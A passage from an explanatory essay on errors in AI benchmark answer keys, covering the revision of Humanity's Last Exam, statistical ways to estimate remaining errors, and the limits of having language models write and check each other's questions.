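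The proportion of HLE that was sound is probably higher than 27%. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, and checkers often marked a question "uncertain" because they couldn't tell whether it was sound. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could establish the right answer reliably. Among the engineering and humanities questions they hadn't approved at the first stage, they marked far more as uncertain than they found to contain errors.

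The repairs had a large effect on scores. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only items whose question or key changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
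| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many items had changes that affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed items and 9.95 points overall. If its results on the other items stayed about the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of all items. The same calculation gives the same share for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That is well above the makers' 15.4%, though some of the edits corrected symbols or formatting and wouldn't count as disagreements between experts.

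Wrong answer keys lower scores more now than when HLE was new, because models can answer more of the questions. If 15% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, a model that can answer 10% of the sound questions loses 1.5 points, while one that can answer 60% loses 9. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium list o1 at 8.0% and GPT-5 at 25.3%. The blogger ddxgz reports in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced, reached 49.8% without tools.

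Errors in HLE also made models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence differs from their accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. Some of the answers that had counted as confident mistakes were probably right.

Part of the improvement may have come from moving some keys towards the answers models tend to give, because models proposed some of the repairs with earlier model answers in view. Human experts made the final choice, but they could see the models' suggestions. The procedure ended with that choice and a model's audit of the repaired item. Having new experts solve a sample of the revised items without seeing the keys would show how much of the gain is real. Most of it probably is, because models had so often missed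 the original keys.

Expert corrections can also be disputed. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose words, which the main model accepts or rejects. An HLE question asked how often the main model should accept the proposals if both models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who has run the test might well defend the original, and HLE's makers wanted to include this kind of practical knowledge. The question seems to be missing an assumption, so a safer repair would have it state whether to ignore rounding. Two new solvers could then confirm that only one answer remains.

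Phan and colleagues have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. Updates make a test more accurate but break comparisons with older scores. Each result therefore needs a version number, and models need to be tested on the new version before they are compared. The revised scores in the table include the 689 uncertain questions, whose answer keys nobody has confirmed. Separate scores for these and for the 1,811 approved and revised questions would be more informative.

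## Estimating how many errors remain

Nobody can count the errors that every round of checking has missed, but there are several ways to estimate how many are left.

### The arithmetic of repeated checking

Take 1,000 candidates, of which 200 (20%) are wrong. In each round, reviewers catch and discard 70% of the wrong items still present, and they never reject a sound one. The first round catches 140 and leaves 60 wrong items among 860, or 7.0%. The second catches 42 of those 60 and leaves 18 among 818, or 2.2%. In general, if *d* is the share of candidates that are wrong and *p* is the share of the remaining errors that each round catches, then after *k* rounds

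wrong share of kept items = *d*(1 − *p*)ᵏ / (*d*(1 − *p*)ᵏ + 1 − *d*)

A third round would bring the figure down to 0.7%. In practice progress is slower, because *p* falls once the easy errors are gone, as in the last section's example.

Some errors may be invisible to every reviewer. Take the question "What is the largest desert in the world?" with the key "the Sahara". Antarctica is larger, but reviewers who don't know that it counts as a desert will approve the key in every round. Suppose 50 of the 200 wrong items are of this kind, and each round catches 70% of the remaining visible errors. On average, 45 of the 150 visible errors survive the first round and 13.5 survive the second. Adding the 50 invisible errors gives 63.5 wrong items among 863.5, or 7.4%. Even endless checking would leave 50 wrong items among 850, or 5.9%.

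The project could not learn this from its own records. Its reviewers would catch 105 errors in the first round, about 32 in the second and 9 in the third, the same numbers they would catch if the dataset had started with 150 wrong items, all visible to them.

Reviewers also reject sound items. If they reject 5% of them in each round, 722 of the 800 sound items are left after two rounds, and the 18 wrong ones make up 2.4% of the dataset instead of 2.2%. Losing 78 sound items matters more than that small increase. Many of them will be hard, since a reviewer who answers an item incorrectly will disagree with its key, so the test becomes easier. False rejections also make progress hard to judge, because in a third round these reviewers would reject about 49 items, of which only 13 would be wrong.

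### What agreement measures

The formula requires *d* and *p*, but usually neither is known. Many projects instead report how often their reviewers agree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examines 298 papers that introduced human-annotated text datasets. About 52% reported some measure of agreement, but only 18% reported an error rate.

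Cohen's kappa, the measure that Kell and colleagues used for their medical questions, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 92, then they both accept 86, both reject 6, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. It is lower than the raw agreement of 92% because the reviewers often disagree about what to reject. Of the 14 items that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 6.

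When almost every item gets the same verdict, kappa can be close to zero even though agreement is high. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters assessed 20 extracts from medical records. On one checklist item they agreed 97% of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was only 0.027. The rarer verdict was used too seldom to give much evidence of whether the raters could recognise cases that called for it. Triage verdicts are often lopsided in the same way, so a project should publish the four counts (both accept, both reject, and each reviewer rejecting alone) as well as kappa.

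Neither measure shows that the agreed answer is right, because both are calculated from the verdicts alone. The 86 items that both reviewers accepted might include no wrong keys or twenty, and kappa would be 0.56 in either case. Two reviewers who wrongly believe the Sahara is the largest desert will both accept it as the answer. Showing both reviewers the same AI suggestion makes such mistaken agreement more likely.

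Low agreement doesn't prove that keys are wrong either, since some questions are matters of judgement. Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate" and one above 0.80 as "almost perfect", but Klie and colleagues point out that these boundaries are arbitrary.

### Checking a random sample

A more direct method is to draw finished items at random, have experts check them carefully, and count the errors. The sample has to be random because a set of suspicious-looking items will contain more errors than the dataset as a whole.

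Small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) calculates that if 5% of a batch of 1,000 items are wrong, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with a sample of 100 and 2.75 with a sample of 200. In the earlier survey of text datasets, the median sample was 200 items, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

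A larger sample doesn't help if the people checking it miss errors. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention, such as a person and an employer. Its makers checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were. Sample size can't be the main explanation for this gap, though Klie and colleagues cite it as a reason to use larger samples. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, give or take 15. The makers found about 20, so they must have missed most of the errors or applied a looser standard. A larger sample checked in the same way would have produced the same low figure with a smaller margin of error.

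A sample may contain no errors even when the dataset does. If a share *r* of the dataset is wrong, the chance that all *n* sampled items are correct is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. The limit is therefore about 6% for an error-free sample of 50 and 1% for an error-free sample of 300.

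*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Similarly, the limit for a dataset depends on how many errors the checker notices. If the checker notices only 70% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.7*n*), so a clean sample of 300 rules out error rates above 1.4% rather than 1%.

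A project that only needs to decide whether to stop can use *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing. The project decides in advance how many items to inspect and how many errors to tolerate. For example, it might check 200 items from a large dataset and accept the dataset if no more than five are wrong. A dataset with 1% wrong keys would pass about 98% of the time, and one with 5% would pass about 6% of the time. Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate, although it gives only a pass or a fail.

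### Stopping after a clean round

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, stopped checking their dataset, MACE, after a round that turned up no errors. MACE has 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one winner of an award between two years. The answer key has to list every valid winner, or a model that names an omitted one will be wrongly marked incorrect.

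MACE covers six subject areas. Its facts came from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, except in mathematics, where a rule generated them. After automatic filtering, two annotators independently checked the entries in each area for accuracy and completeness, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.94. The team then spot-checked 50 random entries per area. When they found an error, they reviewed all entries with the same relation or type of subject. They repeated the spot-check until a full round found no errors, which took two rounds.

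The 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on a single area's error rate at about 6% when 50 entries are clean. The limit is somewhat lower for areas with few entries, because 50 is a large part of the total. The five Wikidata areas together had 250 clean entries, so the limit on their average error rate is about 1.2%. This is a good result, but it is far from proof that no errors remain.

Repeating a check until it finds no errors also makes it more likely that a dataset will pass by chance. If 3% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors 22% of the time. With five such samples and no corrections between them, the chance that at least one will be clean is 71%. Wang and colleagues corrected errors as they went and needed only two rounds, so this probably made little difference to MACE. A project that needs many rounds should draw one last, larger sample after its final corrections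 and report the result whatever it is.

The 6% limit also applies to facts, not to finished questions. The team generated 9,384 candidate questions from 175 awards and selected 2,000 of them, so one missing winner could make many answer keys incomplete.

The kappa of 0.94 shows that the annotators applied the same standard. It is weaker evidence that the answer keys are complete, because both annotators checked the entries against supporting information from Wikidata. If Wikidata omits a winner, both could easily miss the omission, and their agreement would raise the kappa. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only awards with a continuous yearly record. Comparing a sample with the award-givers' own lists would show how well that worked.

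### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many items both missed. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, a Danish waterway (Webster and Kemp, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, 2012). Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection (*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, 2004).

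Two reviewers check the same items separately. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has therefore found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

estimated total = first count × second count / overlap = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Between them, the reviewers have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so an estimated four remain.

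The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first one missed as an error the first one found. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose there are 60 wrong keys, 20 of which neither reviewer can recognise. The two lists could be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 40 wrong keys with four left to find, when 24 would actually remain.

The estimate is also too low if some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer catches 90% of 30 easy errors and 20% of 30 hard ones, and their misses are otherwise unrelated, each finds 33 errors on average, and 25.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total is then about 43 instead of 60. The reviewers would seem to have missed only about two errors, when they had actually missed between 19 and 20. A later section discusses how far language models share mistakes, which matters when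 both reviewers are language models.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that estimates for software documents also tended to be too low, most of all with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, it recommends a capture-recapture model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Most question datasets have only two or three reviewers per item.

The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. If two reviewers find five errors each, the estimated total is 12.5 if both found two of the same errors, but 25 if they found only one in common.

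Some problems push the estimate up. If the first reviewer's list also contains six sound items that the second reviewer didn't flag, the calculation becomes 36 × 24 / 18 = 48. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, which counted how often parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis refer to each other. They knew the true number from the compiled files. When 81.8% of a text search's matches were correct, the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The estimate will also be too high if reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on calculations and the other on wording, because few errors will appear on both lists.

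In *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) tried to make such estimates less sensitive to false alarms. Their method tracks how often the majority verdict on an item changes as more people check it, instead of counting every item that someone has flagged. It covers only errors that a large enough crowd would recognise, so it would miss the desert question if most people believed the answer was the Sahara.

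A third person should remove false alarms before anyone calculates the overlap between the reviewers' findings. If the reviewers worked separately on the same task, the resulting estimate of remaining errors is best read as a minimum. An estimate of 40 is a good reason to continue checking, but an estimate of four isn't enough reason to stop.

### Planting known errors

A project can measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by mixing items with known errors into the pool. Klie and colleagues found that 9% of the papers in their survey used control questions, which have known answers. Control questions are usually used to assess individual annotators, but they can also help estimate how many errors remain.

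If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find 35 natural errors, the estimated total number of natural errors is 35 / 0.7 = 50, so an estimated 15 remain. This estimate is rough because only 30 errors were planted. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 85%, so the total could plausibly be from 41 to 69. The project team can measure false rejections similarly by planting items known to be sound. The team has to keep a list of everything it planted and remove the faulty items before release.

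The main advantage of planted errors over capture-recapture is that they can expose a blind spot that all the reviewers share. If a project's organizers plant the desert question and every reviewer approves it, the organizers know that the reviewers all missed an error.

But planted errors may be easier to see than natural ones. The quickest way to plant an error is to mark a random distractor as the key, and anyone who solves the question is likely to notice. The person or model that wrote a natural wrong key missed the error, so a reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 50% of the natural ones, and find 45 natural errors. The estimated total will be 45 / 0.9 = 50, which implies that five remain, when the true total is 90 and 45 remain.

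Differences this large are realistic. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the gap between simple slips and errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules was even wider. Planting only slips would lead a project to greatly overestimate how well its reviewers detect harder errors, so a project should plant several types of error and calculate a detection rate for each.

Real mistakes make better test material than invented ones. Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments by Briand and colleagues, who put real defects back into four software requirements documents before professionals inspected them. Each document had 15 to 29 defects, which had arisen during writing or come to light later in development. A question dataset could reuse the wrong answer keys that its editors corrected in earlier rounds and give them to reviewers who haven't seen them. These errors are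 probably still too easy to find, because someone has already found them once.

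## When a model checks questions written by a model

Checking questions takes far more work than drafting them, so many projects give part of the checking to a language model. One model writes a question and its key. The same model or a similar one then answers the question or grades the key, and the project takes agreement as proof that the key is right. But if both models have learned the same error, they will agree on a wrong key. This loss of independent evidence is an example of circularity. Circularity can also distort models' scores on the finished test, but that is a separate problem, since a test can favour one model even if every key is right.

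### What the checker has to go on

Suppose a model writes this item: "Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to 25. How many zeros does the result end in?" The options are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the key is 5. The explanation given is that each final zero needs a factor of 5, and that there are five multiples of 5 up to 25. But 25 is 5 × 5 and supplies two factors of 5, so the right answer is 6.

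A checker that sees the key and the explanation has to find the flaw in an argument that looks sound, much like the Swedish coders who checked codes a colleague had already assigned. A checker that solves the question without seeing them isn't swayed by that argument, but it may arrive at the same one, since counting the multiples of 5 is the obvious method. A program that does the multiplication and counts the zeros will return 6 whatever the models answer. A source document can settle a factual question in the same way.

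The program helps only because it uses a different method. If the checking model writes code that counts multiples of 5, the code will return 5 and appear to confirm the key.

Seeing an answer can sway a model even on questions it normally gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, other AI agents named the same wrong person as a past vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, and the model changed its answer to match theirs. This is stronger pressure than a single wrong answer key, so a checker that sees the key would probably be misled less often. The result is still a good reason to hide the key from models as well as people.

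Models don't always defer to the answer they are shown. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told models to grade replies by the reference they were given. GPT-4o often marked replies wrong even when they matched the reference. Its grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, but only from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell by one to two percentage points in each case. Because the models were told to follow the reference, these results don't measure how well they check answer keys. However, the results suggest that a model like GPT-4o is more likely to object to an absurd key than to a plausible one, and most wrong keys that a model drafts are plausible.

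### What agreement is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 four-option questions and gives 10% of them the wrong answer key. A second model, which also errs 10% of the time, answers them without seeing the key, and the project keeps every question on which the two agree.

If the writer's and checker's errors are independent, the checker agrees with 810 of the 900 correct keys. It also errs on 10 of the 100 items with wrong keys. Each item has three wrong options, so about a third of those errors match the writer's, and the checker agrees with roughly 3.3 wrong keys.

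Now suppose the checker repeats 60 of the writer's 100 errors and answers the other 40 items correctly. Its overall error rate is still 10%, so its remaining 40 errors fall on items with correct keys, and it agrees with the other 860 correct keys.

| Per 1,000 items | Independent errors | Checker repeats 60% of the writer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct keys it agrees with | 810 | 860 |
| Wrong keys it agrees with | 3.3 | 60 |
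| Wrong share of agreed keys | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Disagreements | 187 | 80 |

The check reduces the share of wrong keys from 10% to 0.4% if the checker's errors are independent of the writer's, but only to 6.5% if the two share errors. Testing the checker on its own would not reveal the difference, because it is 90% accurate in both cases. The project's records would also be misleading, because the check with shared errors produces more agreement (92% of items instead of 81%) and fewer disputes to settle.

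### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises only because both models are accurate.

On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions from MMLU, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

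This 60% differs from the 60% in the table because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a checker erred on half of the writer's 100 mistakes and gave the writer's wrong answer on 60% of those, it would repeat 30 of the 100. With the same overall error rate as before, about 3.4% of the agreed keys would be wrong.

Random picking is also a weak baseline. Good distractors are meant to be tempting, so people who get a question wrong will often choose the same wrong option too.

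Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for pairs with the same developer and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same underlying architecture. On HELM, pairs with the same developer agreed only 2 points more often, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often.

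The study measures these associations but doesn't establish their causes. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods, and developers often build a new model from an older one. Two Llama models, one built on a version of the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

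It is less clear why accurate models agree more. They may be learning the same things, including the same misconceptions, from much the same text. Wrong answer keys in the benchmark could also explain part of it, since they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a weak one's. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one. The true overlap between strong models' errors may therefore be smaller than it looks.

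Adding more models doesn't help much if they share errors. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli converted the overlap in their errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

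Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, 99.99% of those verdicts would have been right, but only 90.9% were. The panel did no better than its best member, except on one dataset, where it was ahead by a negligible 0.2 points. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings, and the figures for factual questions may differ. But the estimate was much the same when the judges chose the better of two replies.

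Even judges that work in different ways can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. On the errors that one of them, Jev, made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated these errors too. Most of the tasks involved grading essays or conversations on a scale, and the judges may have agreed partly because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had written down.

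### Looking for contradictions

Finding shared errors normally requires someone who knows the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proposes a way to find some of them without an answer key. Each model is given two opposite statements separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, even if nobody knows which statement is false.

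A project could adapt this to multiple-choice items by asking a checker model about each option separately. If the model accepts both "the Sahara" and "Antarctica" as the largest desert in the earlier question, its answers contradict each other, and a person should review the item.

The method fails when models are wrong but consistent. A model that accepts the Sahara as the largest desert and rejects Antarctica hasn't contradicted itself, and two models that both do this agree just as two correct models would. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the models' verdicts alone aren't enough to determine how often this happens, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other statement were the true one.

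In a test of 15 models on up to five datasets, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset and after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The method is worth using because it finds these shared errors with no extra work. But it will probably find fewer as models become more consistent, because errors that agree with a model's other answers produce no contradiction.

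Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore be better than one whose errors are less correlated, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation may rise with accuracy.

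### The answer that a judge receives

Models also check answer keys indirectly when they grade replies and people treat an unexpected grade as a sign of a faulty question or key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how such grading depends on the reference answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 replies.

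Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, each received a correct and an incorrect reply to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Questions GPT-4o had answered | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

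Without help, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer itself. On the others, it judged worse with its own wrong answer as a reference than with no reference. This seriously limits a model that checks answer keys, because the items that most need checking are often the hard ones. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model could answer more of these questions, but a project that selects for difficulty will keep the questions that current models get wrong.

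A reference that looks right but contains an error can be worse than an irrelevant one. When the researchers edited expert answers to make them wrong, the model judges' average agreement with the human experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an answer to a different question. Published benchmarks also contain such errors. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those answers were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

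Encouragingly, people don't have to write every reference answer themselves. When the references were GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct, agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for references that experts wrote. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a person confirm that the answer is right.

### Errors of omission

A wrong answer key appears on the page, but a missing assumption or a valid answer that the key leaves out does not. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes, which doctors increasingly have AI systems draft from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy in which one fact was removed, added or altered. They then had models judge each note against the transcript.

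The judges gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, depending on the judge's design. When a fact was missing, the figure was only 50% to 63%, and chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several judgements didn't solve the problem.

The model did better when it first listed the facts that the transcript established and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another detected 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

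The procedure for clinical notes is easy to adapt to questions. A project can have a model list every assumption behind the answer key and look for each one in the question, instead of asking it whether anything is missing. For "What does £100 grow to in two years at 5% interest?", the list would include "The bank compounds once a year", which the question doesn't state. Incomplete keys are harder to detect because a model can't look for an answer that it doesn't think of. Fox and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues that found this limitation in models reviewing answer keys.

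### One model in both roles

In *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human LLM Hybrid Pipeline*, DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the questions and served as the automated checker. It wrote explanations for 3,621 exam questions, turned those explanations into new questions, and answered them. After people reviewed the results, DeepSeek-R1 answered every question again, with up to five attempts to match the key. It failed all five on 1,991 questions, which then went to a panel of medical experts.

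This is a very lenient test. A checker that guessed at random would match the key at least once in five attempts 76% of the time on the four-option questions and 67% of the time on the five-option ones. DeepSeek-R1 would also tend to repeat its original answers. It would probably fail to match a key that a reviewer had corrected, which would send a sound item to the panel, and match a wrong key that the reviewer had missed, which would let the item through.

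As a final safeguard, at least two human experts had to agree on each item's answer and wording, and the team removed or replaced any item on which they could not agree. The dataset's accuracy therefore depends mainly on how independently those experts worked. The first reviewers were a weaker safeguard because they could see the model's answers. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one model may have introduced biases in style and coverage. That reliance also weakens the re-answering check.

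### A generator and verifier with unclear roles

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark with 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 240 open-ended ones. One model drafted the multiple-choice questions from reference material, and a verifier passed or failed each draft against a checklist. The verifier then gave each passing draft a score from 0 to 10, and the team sampled the final set from those that scored above 8.

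The paper lists Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B together as "Teacher and Verifier LLM" and doesn't specify which model wrote the multiple-choice questions or which checked them. One model may have checked its own work, so this benchmark is not a confirmed example of checking by a different model family.

The verifier also saw the answer key, the explanation and the source text, so it was reviewing an argument rather than solving a question. Access to the source is a strength because the verifier could compare the keyed answer with something people had written, but it helps less in spotting a second defensible answer. One sample question asks what technique the SHOTPUT malware uses to obscure its files. The keyed answer is "XOR encoding", and one distractor is "Cryptography". Since XOR encoding is a simple way of scrambling data with an encryption key, a security specialist could reasonably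 defend both.

People inspected samples of the multiple-choice questions, and the team reports that the samples met its criteria. The open-ended questions had a stronger check. Each one had to pass both models, at least one of which hadn't written it, and a person then verified it.

### Making the check more independent

Using a checker from a different model family is easy to arrange but improves the check only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when the families differed, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A project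 should choose the most accurate checker available and treat a different developer as a bonus.

*Key-blind solving* removes the influence of the key and the explanation. It takes almost no effort when the solver is a model, so there is little reason to skip it. It does not remove the influence of beliefs that the two models already share. The 6.5% in the earlier calculation is for a checker that never saw the key.

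*Source retrieval* gives the checker evidence that neither model produced. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the balanced accuracy of a model judging answers (the average of its accuracy on sound answers and on faulty ones) rose from 0.645 to 0.852 when it also had the relevant source knowledge. The checker should look for a different source from the one behind the question. In the earlier example about moons, the article that misled the writer would also have misled the checker.

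*Executable checks* are the best option for questions that a program can settle, such as calculations and database queries. However, a model that misreads the question when turning it into code will write a program that answers a different question. A person can reduce this risk by reading the code or by having a second program solve the problem by brute force. A program that only compares a model's reply with the answer key can't replace these checks, because it assumes the key is right.

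*Human adjudication* works only if people also check items on which the models agree. In the calculation with shared errors, the two models disagree on 80 items. If people settle all 80 correctly, they fix 40 wrong keys, but another 60 remain among the 920 items on which the models agree. Disagreements are still a good place to look first, and audits led by models have found many wrong keys that way. The project should also have people solve a random sample of the agreed items without seeing the keys. A sample of 200 would contain about 13 wrong keys on average if the models shared errors as in the example, but only about one if their errors were independent.

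## Using model disagreement to find wrong answer keys

A model that agrees with an answer key may share the writer's mistake. Disagreement is more useful because it means that at least one of the two answers is wrong or that the question has two defensible answers, which is also a defect. Auditors can therefore have strong models answer a whole dataset and have people judge the items where a model's answer differs from the key.

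1. One or more strong models solve every item without seeing the key.
2. A program flags the items where their answer differs from the key.
3. Someone gathers evidence that could settle the matter, such as a calculation or an official source.
4. A person solves the item key-blind, then weighs both answers against the evidence. Ideally the form doesn't show which answer is the key.
5. An editor corrects whatever was at fault, which may be the key, the wording, the options or the grading program.
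6. Two new people solve the corrected item, as they would any revised item.

For example, one MMLU question asks how importing an entertainment system from China affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The answer key was that both fall, but twelve models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so a $500 import adds $500 to consumption, takes $500 from net exports and leaves the total unchanged. An editor should change the key.

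### How often a disputed key is wrong

The value of a disagreement depends on how good the solver is. As before, let *r* be the share of items with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on sound items, and *b* the rate at which it matches wrong keys. Then

share of disputed items with a wrong key = *r*(1 − *b*) / (*r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the model's answer matches a tenth of those. If the model gets 60% of the correctly keyed items right, about 11% of the items where it disagrees with the key have wrong keys. That share rises to 49% if the model gets 95% right, and to 83% if it gets 99% right. If it gets only 2% right, the share is under 5%, so reviewing these items is no better than reviewing items picked at random.

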